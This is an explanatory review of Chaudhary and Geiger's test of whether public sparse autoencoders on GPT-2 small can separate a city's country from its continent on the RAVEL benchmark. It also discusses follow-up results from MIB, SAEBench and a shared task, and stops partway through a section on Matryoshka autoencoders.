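# Chaudhary and Geiger's test of open-source sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small

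## Background: sparse autoencoders, interventions and the RAVEL benchmark

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, hoping to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by reverse engineering its computation.

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) complained that researchers had worked more on scaling SAEs than on evaluating them. They tested whether four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could separate the model's information about a city's country from its information about the city's continent. One SAE roughly matched a baseline that uses no SAE, the other three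 fell below it, and none came near a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger also helped create DAS, RAVEL (the benchmark used in the test) and a later benchmark called MIB, so much of the evidence on this question comes from overlapping groups of authors.

### Why single neurons are poor units

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of 768 numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and whatever the earlier layers have written. A neuron, in Chaudhary and Geiger's usage, is a single one of those 768 numbers, taken as it is. (Elsewhere the word often means a unit inside one of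 the model's feed-forward layers.)

One neuron tends to respond to many concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A single concept also usually involves many neurons. Someone who wants to change one fact inside the model therefore can't just find its neuron and turn it up or down.

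Both of those examples come from outside the residual stream. Within the stream there is, if anything, less reason to expect interpretable neurons because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. Rotating the whole vector, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Neurons are therefore a sensible but fairly low baseline, which any proposed replacement ought to beat.

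A common explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) describe the network as giving each concept its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. The directions have to overlap because there are more of them than there are dimensions. This can still work if most concepts are absent from most text, since overlapping directions are then seldom active together.

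### What a sparse autoencoder does

If superposition is right, the thing to recover is the set of directions. An SAE attempts this without any labels. It takes a hidden vector $x$, rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list as well as it can:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_x) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a fixed offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds another offset, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $f$ is one SAE feature. More generally, a feature is one coordinate of any space a researcher uses to describe the hidden vector, so a neuron is also a feature. The second line, the decoder, gives each feature a direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength.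 Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons this way, using SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a very large set of hidden vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the SAE's reconstruction is from the original vector. The second term adds up the sizes of all the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. Researchers hope that the resulting features will match concepts a person would recognise, and that changing a few of them will change the model's behaviour predictably.

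The loss doesn't guarantee that. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder that activates one feature at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each, but it would have no interesting structure. Good reconstruction and sparsity are therefore weak evidence that the features are useful for anything else.

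The same paper popularised the top-k SAE, a variant that keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each vector and sets the rest to zero. Because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, the loss is just the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Removing the penalty also avoids shrinkage, since the penalty pushes every active feature toward zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues released a suite of top-k SAEs for GPT-2 small, and one of the four SAEs in Chaudhary and Geiger's test is theirs. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) also uses top-k SAEs to avoid shrinkage.

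### Interchange interventions

A feature can correlate with the country a city is in without the model ever using it. To find out whether the model does use it, one has to change the feature and watch the output. The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is a disciplined way to do that. It runs the model on one prompt, the base, while fixing chosen features to the values they take on a second prompt, the source. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $b$ for the base, $s$ for the source and $F$ for the chosen features, the procedure is

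$$v = \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{M}, s, F), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow v}(b)$$

The experimenter first runs the model on the source and records the values $v$ of the chosen features. The experimenter then runs the model on the base, overwrites those features with $v$, and lets the later layers compute the answer $\hat{y}$. Because $v$ comes from a real prompt, each chosen feature takes a value that it has on some input, which an arbitrary edit would not ensure.

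Take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, and ask the model two things about Paris, its country and its continent. The swap happens in the residual stream at the token for the city. If there are separate "country" and "continent" features, the answers should come out like this:

| Features that take their Tokyo values | Country prompt about Paris | Continent prompt about Paris |
|---|---|---|
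| None | France | Europe |
| "Country" features | Japan | Europe |
| "Continent" features | France | Asia |
| The whole vector | Japan | Asia |

(The introduction of Chaudhary and Geiger's paper reverses the continent answer in the third row. Their method section states the rule correctly.)

To make the swap with an SAE, the experimenter encodes both vectors, exchanges the chosen SAE features, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The new vector lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, whichever features were exchanged, so an SAE can score lower just because it damages the model's knowledge of Paris. Swapping neurons avoids this problem because it involves no reconstruction.

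### RAVEL

RAVEL turns this kind of swap into a benchmark. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, published it in February 2024 to compare interpretability methods on one task, which is to change a single attribute of an entity inside a model and leave its other attributes alone. It covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
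| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

The experimenter filters this material before scoring to keep facts the model gets right, since a failed swap means little if the model couldn't give the city's location in the first place. For Meta's Llama 2 7B language model, Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities, and the model answered 94% to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type. They also held out either entities or prompt templates for the final test, so that a method can't succeed by memorising its training examples.

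The scoring has two parts. Suppose the features $F$ are meant to carry attribute $A$, the base prompt $x$ asks for attribute $A$ of entity $E$, and the source prompt $x'$ mentions another entity $E'$. Write $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the model's answer after the swap. The Cause score is the share of cases in which the answer changes to the source entity's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x, x') = A_{E'}\right]$$

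The Isolation score, Iso for short, uses prompts $x^*$ that ask about some other attribute $A^*$ of the base entity. It is the share of cases in which that answer stays put, averaged over the $n - 1$ attributes that are not the target:

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\right]$$

The disentangle score is the plain average of the two:

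$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}\right)$$

On a pair of prompts like the one in this example, a method has shown some ability to separate the two facts only if its disentangle score is above 50%. Suppose the target is the country, and someone replaces the entire Paris vector with the Tokyo vector. The country prompt now gives Japan, as intended, so Cause is 1. The continent prompt gives Asia when it should still give Europe, so Iso is 0, and the disentangle score for the pair is 50%. Doing nothing also scores 50%, because the continent prompt still gives Europe, so Iso is 1, but the country prompt still gives France, so Cause is 0.

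The highest achievable score is also uncertain. A city's country determines its continent, so no real city is in both Japan and Europe. If a model infers the continent from the country after the point of the swap, the swap can't change one without changing the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and that there may be no set of features that reaches 100%. In Llama 2 7B, they found that even their best supervised method did not disentangle country from language. They also tested their own SAE, which scored lower than every method trained on interventions.

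### Choosing features with a binary mask

Chaudhary and Geiger choose which features to swap by learning a binary mask, an on/off choice for each feature. Each choice starts as a value between off and on, and training gradually pushes it to one or the other. Trying every combination would be infeasible, because 768 neurons alone allow $2^{768}$ of them.

Each feature $i$ gets an adjustable number $m_i$. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squashes $m_i / T$ into the range from 0 to 1, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The result decides how much of the feature comes from the source and how much from the base:

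$$v = (1 - \sigma(m/T)) \odot v_b + \sigma(m/T) \odot v_s$$

Here $v_b$ and $v_s$ are the feature values on the base and the source, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The model runs on the base prompt with the blend $v$ in place. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers $m$ to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model gives the intended answer less probability. The language model and the SAE stay frozen.

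Meanwhile, the temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 in Chaudhary and Geiger's runs. At a temperature of 10, a feature with $m_i = 1$ takes about 52% of its value from the source, which makes it an almost even mix of the source and base values. At 0.1, the same feature takes more than 99.99% from the source, while a feature with $m_i = -1$ ends up keeping its base value.

The training examples include both kinds of prompt. When the mask is for "country", the target answer is Japan on the country prompt and Europe on the continent prompt, so swapping everything raises the loss on the second and swapping nothing raises it on the first. In the original RAVEL paper, Huang and colleagues instead picked SAE features with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute. A classifier finds features that carry information about the country, whether or not the model uses them. Training a mask selects features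 that change the answer, which is closer to what the benchmark measures. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) followed Chaudhary and Geiger in using a mask in *SAEBench*, a later evaluation suite for SAEs.

### Distributed alignment search

A mask can only select from existing features, while DAS constructs new ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS and used a toy network to show why this difference can matter.

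The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer from false to true. But the first neuron mixes both inputs. Its source value, 0.60, plus the second neuron's base value, 0.94, is 1.54, so swapping only the first neuron leaves the answer false. Undoing the rotation separates the inputs, so the first can be swapped on its own. This gives (1, 1), and after rotating back the neurons sum to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

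In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The rotation is an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns the hidden vector without stretching it and which one can undo exactly, so a round trip loses nothing. $R$ starts out random. At each step the method rotates the base and source vectors, copies the chosen coordinates of the source into the base, rotates back and lets the model finish. The loss is

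$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{get}(\mathcal{M}, s, F)}(b),\; y\right)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the intended answer and $F$ is now a set of coordinates of $Rh$, the rotated hidden vector. Gradient descent changes $R$ and leaves the language model alone. In the original method the experimenter had to decide by hand how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that choice part of the training, and Chaudhary and Geiger likewise learn the mask and the rotation together.

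DAS therefore uses the intended answers both to shape its features and to select among them. An SAE learns its features from general text, with no reference to cities, and the answers are used only afterwards, to fit a mask that selects among those fixed features. DAS also has far more numbers to adjust. A mask over neurons has 768, while the rotation matrix for GPT-2 small has nearly 590,000 entries, although they can't all vary independently because the matrix must be orthogonal. For these reasons Chaudhary and Geiger call DAS a skyline, a score from a method with extra help that indicates how much separation is achievable. Researchers disagree about whether it is a fair standard for SAEs.

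## The GPT-2 experiment: design, results and what the scores mean

### Forty cities

Chaudhary and Geiger used only the cities from RAVEL and two of their attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five worked examples before each question. The country prompt begins "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada", continues with Beijing, Miami, Santiago and London, and ends just before the country of the city being tested. The continent prompt lists the same five cities with their continents.

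Chaudhary and Geiger kept the 40 cities that had single-token names and for which the model gave both answers correctly. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gives 1,600 combinations of base and source, which matches the number of interventions they report for each target. They used 70% of the interventions for training, 10% for validation and 20%, or 320, for the final test.

The split is random over pairs, unlike RAVEL's own splits, so the cities in the test also appear in training. Chaudhary and Geiger say they chose this easier split to give the SAEs the best chance, but it probably helps DAS at least as much, since DAS has far more parameters to fit. When Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama 2 7B, their best version of DAS scored 65.6% on new prompts about entities seen in training and 60.1% on new entities.

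Every swap happens in the residual stream at the city's token, just after one of the model's twelve blocks. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the output of the second block. Chaudhary and Geiger wanted layers where DAS does much better than neurons, because otherwise an SAE would have no room to improve on neurons. They found this gap in the early layers. Their detailed results cover layers 1 and 5.

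### The four autoencoders

The four SAEs differ in what their makers trained them to preserve.

The Bloom SAE is the standard kind. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released a set of twelve, each with about 25,000 features and trained on 300 million tokens of web text in passages of 128 tokens.

The OpenAI SAE is a top-k SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens. They centred every vector and scaled it to length 1 before encoding it. They also added a second loss to revive features that had stopped activating, because most of the features in a large SAE can otherwise do so.

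The other two come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that ordinary SAEs optimise the wrong thing. A feature can matter a great deal for rebuilding the vector and hardly at all for what the model goes on to predict, so an SAE may spend much of its capacity on detail the model ignores. Their end-to-end SAE (e2e) therefore has no reconstruction loss. During training they put the SAE's output back into the model, let the remaining layers run, and penalise any change in the predicted next token:

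$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's probability distribution over next tokens, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution with the SAE in place, KL measures how far apart the two are, and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty.

An SAE trained like this could reach the right prediction by a route the original model never takes. To discourage that, the second version (e2e+ds, for "downstream") adds the squared difference between the residual stream with and without the SAE at every later layer:

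$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

In this formula, $l$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the vectors at layer $k$ before and after the substitution, and $\beta$ is another weight. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE needs more than twice as many active features per token as either version to have the same effect on the model's predictions. One might expect SAEs trained on what the model does with a vector to do well in a test based on editing the vector and checking the output.

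### The scores

These are the disentangle scores, in percent:

| Features | Layer 1, country targeted | Layer 1, continent targeted | Layer 5, country targeted | Layer 5, continent targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 |

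(For layer 5, the two Apollo columns in Chaudhary and Geiger's main table seem to have their labels the wrong way round, judging by the reconstruction figures in the appendix. The table here follows the appendix. The choice moves no score by more than a point.)

The DAS row shows that a rotation can largely separate the country and continent facts in GPT-2 small, at least for these 40 cities. When DAS changes the country, the continent answer stays correct 93% of the time at layer 1 and 91% at layer 5.

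DAS stays near 95% through the first seven layers and declines after layer 7. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute the decline to the model moving information about the city to other tokens. GPT-2 small produces its answer at the end of the prompt, several tokens after the city, so its attention heads must copy the information forward. After that, editing the city token is too late to change the answer. The appendix confirms this at layer 11, the last layer, where replacing the city token's vector with an SAE's reconstruction leaves every answer correct, however bad the reconstruction, because nothing later in the model uses that vector. Low scores in the late layers are therefore not evidence that the two facts have become harder to separate.

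In the abstract, Chaudhary and Geiger write that "SAEs struggle to reach the neuron baseline". This is fair for three of the four SAEs but understates the performance of the OpenAI SAE, which scores one or two points above the neurons at layer 1 and two or three points below them at layer 5. In the body of the paper, they describe that SAE as matching the baseline without exceeding it, which is closer to the scores.

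Chaudhary and Geiger also suggest that the result reflects progress in SAE design, since the top-k SAE did best. That's plausible, but the four SAEs also differ in size, training text, passage length and scaling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the top-k rule.

### Damage from reconstruction

Some of the low scores owe more to poor reconstruction than to mixed-up features. To measure that damage, Chaudhary and Geiger ran the prompts with a reconstructed vector and no swap. The table gives their results for layer 1, next to the two accuracies that make up the disentangle score when the target is the country:

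| Features | Country answer changes as intended | Continent answer stays correct | Correct after reconstruction alone (country data / continent data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 95 / 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 56 / 47 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84 | 24 | 67 / 35 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86 | 33 | 1 / 0 |

Inserting the Bloom SAE is enough to remove about half of the model's knowledge of these cities. A low disentangle score was therefore almost inevitable whichever features the mask picked, so the SAE's 43% is weak evidence of how country and continent are arranged among its features. At layer 5, its reconstruction preserves 77% and 86% of the answers, and its disentangle scores rise to 64% and 62%.

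The OpenAI SAE's main problem is that changing the country also changes the continent in about half of the cases. The country answer itself changes as intended 95% of the time. Reconstruction is a smaller problem, since it preserves about 95% of the answers.

With the Apollo SAEs at layer 5, swapping some features and keeping others must do harm beyond that of reconstruction. Reconstruction alone leaves between 61% and 84% of the answers correct, depending on the SAE and the data, but when the mask targets the country, the continent answer stays the same only 22% of the time, compared with 49% for neurons. The extra harm may occur because the mixture of swapped and kept features decodes into a vector unlike any the model normally produces.

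Chaudhary and Geiger find weak evidence that end-to-end training helps to preserve what the model can do. At layer 5, the Apollo SAEs have by far the largest reconstruction loss (around 2,400 on the country data, against 644 for the OpenAI SAE), but they preserve nearly as many of the country-data answers. The large loss is expected, since neither Apollo SAE learned to rebuild the vector it receives. Braun and colleagues report that the output vectors of such SAEs are often much shorter than the originals, and that the model can partly compensate because it rescales the residual stream before using it.

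### What a useless mask would score

Neurons involve no reconstruction, so their score of 71 reflects separation alone. That score is less impressive than a comparison with 50% suggests. Swapping everything or nothing earned 50% with Paris and Tokyo, which are on different continents. It would earn more with Paris and Berlin, because the continent answer is "Europe" whatever is swapped, and the method gets credit for it.

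Chaudhary and Geiger don't calculate how far this raises the floor, but their numbers allow an estimate. Let $p$ be the percentage of pairs in which both cities are on the same continent, and $q$ the percentage in which they are in the same country. If swapping the whole vector makes the model treat the base city as the source city, the two crudest masks score as follows:

| Mask | Country targeted | Continent targeted |
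|---|---|---|
| Swap everything | $(100+p)/2$ | $(100+q)/2$ |
| Swap nothing | $(100+q)/2$ | $(100+p)/2$ |

In the top left cell, every country answer changes to the source's, which gives a score of 100. The continent answer stays correct only when the two cities share a continent, which gives a score of $p$. The disentangle score is the average of 100 and $p$.

Two cities in the same country are almost always on the same continent, so $p$ is larger than $q$. A mask that can't separate the facts should therefore swap nearly everything when the target is the country, and nearly nothing when it is the continent. The neuron masks do much the same. At layer 1 they swap 89% of the neurons for the country and 12% for the continent:

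| Neurons at layer 1 | Share swapped | Country accuracy | Continent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country targeted | 89% | 96 | 46 |
| Continent targeted | 12% | 97 | 48 |

The 46 in the first row is how often the continent answer stays the same, and the 48 in the second is how often it changes to the source's continent. If the masks separate nothing, both numbers estimate $p$ and should be about equal, which they are. At layer 5 they are 49 and 46. For the OpenAI SAE, all four numbers are between 48 and 53.

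On this reading, the neuron baseline is roughly the score of a useless mask. This would be exactly true at layer 1 only if $p$ were between 42 and 44. An even spread over six continents would give only about 17, so the cities would have to be concentrated in a few continents. That is plausible for cities famous enough in English to have their own token. For example, with 24 cities in North America, 10 in Europe and 6 in Asia, $p$ would be 44.5.

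The shares swapped are suggestive but can't prove the point alone, because a small set of features can carry a lot of information. DAS also swaps more for the country than for the continent (76% of its rotated directions versus 21%), yet it separates the two very well.

The estimate should be easy to check directly. Chaudhary and Geiger's plot of scores by layer has dotted lines for an "empty intervention", which swaps nothing, but they don't discuss these lines or give their values in the tables. For neurons with the continent targeted, the line should sit at $(100+p)/2$, so the estimate holds if the line is close to 72. Others should also be able to rebuild the list of cities and count, using the code Chaudhary has made public in the SAE-Ravel repository. Huang and colleagues did include the opposite control in the original RAVEL tests, where swapping the whole vector scored about 40% in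 Llama 2 7B. That figure doesn't carry over to GPT-2, because it averages over many attributes and entity types.

If the estimate is right, the OpenAI SAE's near tie with neurons is less impressive than it sounds, because both would barely separate country from continent. The OpenAI SAE might still be slightly better than the neurons, since it scores about the same despite losing 5% of the answers to reconstruction. The gap to DAS would matter more, because DAS would be the only method in the experiment that clearly separates the two attributes.

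### Figures that don't fit together

The strangest result comes from the Apollo e2e+ds SAE at layer 1. After reconstruction alone, the model gets 1% of the country data and none of the continent data right. Yet when the mask swaps "country" features in the same SAE, the model gives the intended country 86% of the time. The swap uses the same encoder and decoder, so it's hard to see how both figures could be correct. Braun and colleagues' tests suggest the reconstruction figure is more likely to be the mistake. With their e2e+ds SAEs at this position, the model's average loss on web text rose from 3.139 by only 0.015 or 0.039, depending on the sparsity setting.

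There may also be a problem with the Bloom SAE. Bloom reports that inserting the layer 1 SAE raises the model's average loss only from 3.3 to 3.33. The average covers all kinds of text, so it could stay low even if the model got much worse at one kind of fact, but so small a rise is surprising if the model lost half of its geographical knowledge. Passage length doesn't seem to explain the drop in knowledge. Another researcher reported in the comments under Bloom's post that these SAEs deteriorate badly beyond 128 tokens, but the five-example prompts are only about 55 words long.

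A mismatch in layer numbering could explain the Bloom scores. Bloom trained each SAE on the input to a block, so SAE 1 belongs after the first block. Chaudhary and Geiger number layers by the output of a block, so their layer 1 comes after the second. If they matched SAEs to layers by number, each Bloom SAE received vectors from one block later than the ones it was trained on. Their appendix gives some support to this. Bloom's twelve SAEs cover the inputs to the twelve blocks, which leaves none for the output of the last, but the appendix reports a Bloom result for layer 11, with a reconstruction loss near 850,000 against about 4,900 for the OpenAI SAE. The paper doesn't settle whether the SAEs were mismatched, so the Bloom scores are poor evidence about standard SAEs until someone checks.

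The layer 1 table contains a smaller error that doesn't affect any score. It gives the Apollo SAEs' continent reconstruction losses as 2,576 and 2,318, but the appendix lists those values for layer 5.

### How far the numbers reach

The test set is small and the paper gives no error bars. If all 320 test interventions counted toward continent accuracy, a result near 48% would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If only half did, it would be about 4. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 40 cities recur throughout. Differences of two or three points between the OpenAI SAE and the neurons mean little, but the gap of more than 20 points between either of them and DAS is far larger than these standard errors. The reconstruction checks appear to use even fewer prompts. The appendix reports their results as exact multiples of 1/112 and 1/128, which suggests 112 and 128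 prompts, with cities repeating among them.

Chaudhary and Geiger also don't report repeated runs with different random starting points, although each masking run took only about an hour on a single graphics card. Repeated runs would have shown whether the masks select similar features each time and, if not, how much the scores vary.

The task is narrow. Country and continent are closely related, and an SAE that mixes them up might still separate a city's language from its latitude, or a laureate's field from their gender. GPT-2 small was also an old model by 2024, and it was so poor at geography that the filter left only 40 cities. Chaudhary and Geiger call their evaluation limited and propose testing more of RAVEL's attributes next, along with larger models that already had public SAEs, including Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Pythia.

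## The same test on larger models and newer autoencoders

Huang and colleagues had included an SAE in the original RAVEL benchmark seven months before Chaudhary and Geiger's test, and it also scored poorly. Other groups have since run versions of the test on models 15 to 70 times the size of GPT-2 small, with newer SAEs.

### The autoencoder in the original RAVEL paper

Huang and colleagues trained their own SAE. For each type of entity, they sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each mentioning an entity from the training set. They recorded Llama 2 7B's hidden vectors, which have 4,096 numbers, on these sentences and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the vectors. They then used a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the SAE's features, and swapped the features with the largest weights.

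They treated principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the hidden vectors vary most, in the same way. These are the disentangle scores at each method's best layer, in percent:

| Features | What guides the choice of features | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
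| Neurons | Interventions, target attribute only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons | Interventions, all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Interventions, target attribute only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS | Interventions, all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE beat principal components by eight or nine points, and the comparison is fair because both used the same selection method. The comparison with neurons is less fair, because only the neuron masks were trained on interventions. The SAE scored three to seven points lower than the neurons, which could be because its features are worse or because the method for choosing them is worse. Its absolute score isn't encouraging, since under RAVEL's definitions an intervention that changes nothing scores about 50.

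Chaudhary and Geiger removed this confound by learning a mask in the same way for neurons and SAE features. They also used public SAEs trained on general text, which are closer to what an interpretability researcher would have available. The best SAE then matched neurons, but DAS still scored more than 20 points higher.

### MIB: Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of mask to two larger models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both have public SAEs for their residual streams, called Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The RAVEL part of MIB covers the country, continent and language of cities.

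Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute the swap should change, and half ask about another attribute. The score is the share of swaps that produce the right answer, so it plays much the same role as the disentangle score. Half of the source prompts are questions about a different attribute, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better result.

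The table gives the average over all layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Features | Gemma 2: continent | Gemma 2: country | Gemma 2: language | Llama 3.1: continent | Llama 3.1: country | Llama 3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| SAE | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
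| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Neurons beat SAE features on all six averages, but only by one to four points. At the best layer on Gemma 2, the SAEs lead by one point on continent and on language but trail by nine on country. The one-point leads mean little because the RAVEL test set has only 1,000 examples, so each single-layer score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and choosing the best of many layers adds some luck.

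On RAVEL, masked SAE features beat principal components on every average, by one to three points. This contradicts the general discussion by Mueller and colleagues, who write that masked SAE features did worst of all the methods except the whole-vector swap. Their statement fits their results on grade-school science questions better.

MIB also includes a control missing from the GPT-2 tables, which is to swap the city's whole vector. This swap replaces everything about the city in early layers and changes nothing in the last layer, so its best-layer score should cover the two crudest strategies and is a useful floor.

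The SAEs do separate continent from the other attributes, scoring 72 on both models against the floor of 62. For country, they score one point below the floor on Gemma 2 and four above it on Llama 3.1. For language, they score three points above the floor on Gemma 2 and level with it on Llama 3.1. Neurons score above the floor for all three attributes on both models, and by more than the SAEs do except for continent and language on Gemma 2. So the estimate that neurons on GPT-2 small scored roughly the same as a useless mask doesn't seem to extend to these models.

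DAS has a smaller lead here than on GPT-2 small. It averages four to nine points more than neurons, and its best layer scores only 64 to 70 on country and language. A rotation that nearly separates two attributes of 40 famous cities in one prompt format may not separate three attributes across many cities and phrasings.

### A higher skyline

DAS isn't the upper limit on these scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used MIB. One team, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered two extensions of DAS that add a non-linear step. The first passes the features through a small neural network during training:

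$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler version keeps only the tanh. On Llama 3.1, it averaged 84 on continent, 70 on country and 72 on language, while ordinary DAS averaged 75, 58 and 63. The full network did no better than the simpler version, with 83, 70 and 72.

These results put SAEs 17 to 20 points behind the best supervised method on Llama 3.1, instead of 8 to 11. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, and they call for further checks. The extra points could partly reflect what the added network learned from the training labels.

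The original DAS runs may also simply have missed a better rotation. Arad and colleagues say that the network operates only during training, so if the final method is an ordinary rotation, the original runs could have found it too. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't search exhaustively for good training settings for any baseline.

### SAEBench and the choice of architecture

Unlike MIB, SAEBench compares SAEs with one another rather than with other methods. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, covering seven architectures, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and a wide range of sparsity. They trained each one on activations from a middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so differences in score are much easier to attribute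 to design than in the GPT-2 experiment.

The RAVEL part of SAEBench uses two entity types, cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Karvonen and colleagues kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate. They trained each mask on 7,000 examples and tested it on another 3,000. In half of the training examples the swap should change the answer, and in the other half it should not. If a name has several tokens, they make the swap at the last one. The skyline is a rotation and mask trained together, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's DAS, which reached a disentangle score of 0.87.

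Standard ReLU SAEs had the lowest RAVEL scores of the seven architectures. Chaudhary and Geiger had guessed that the top-k SAE did best on GPT-2 small because SAE design had improved, and this controlled comparison supports that guess.

The best scores came from Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in December 2024 to address a problem called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for India and another for Asia. Both should be active for an Indian city, but "India" already implies "Asia", so the second activation is redundant. Training for sparsity therefore favours adding the Asia direction to the India feature and using the Asia feature only for the rest of the continent.

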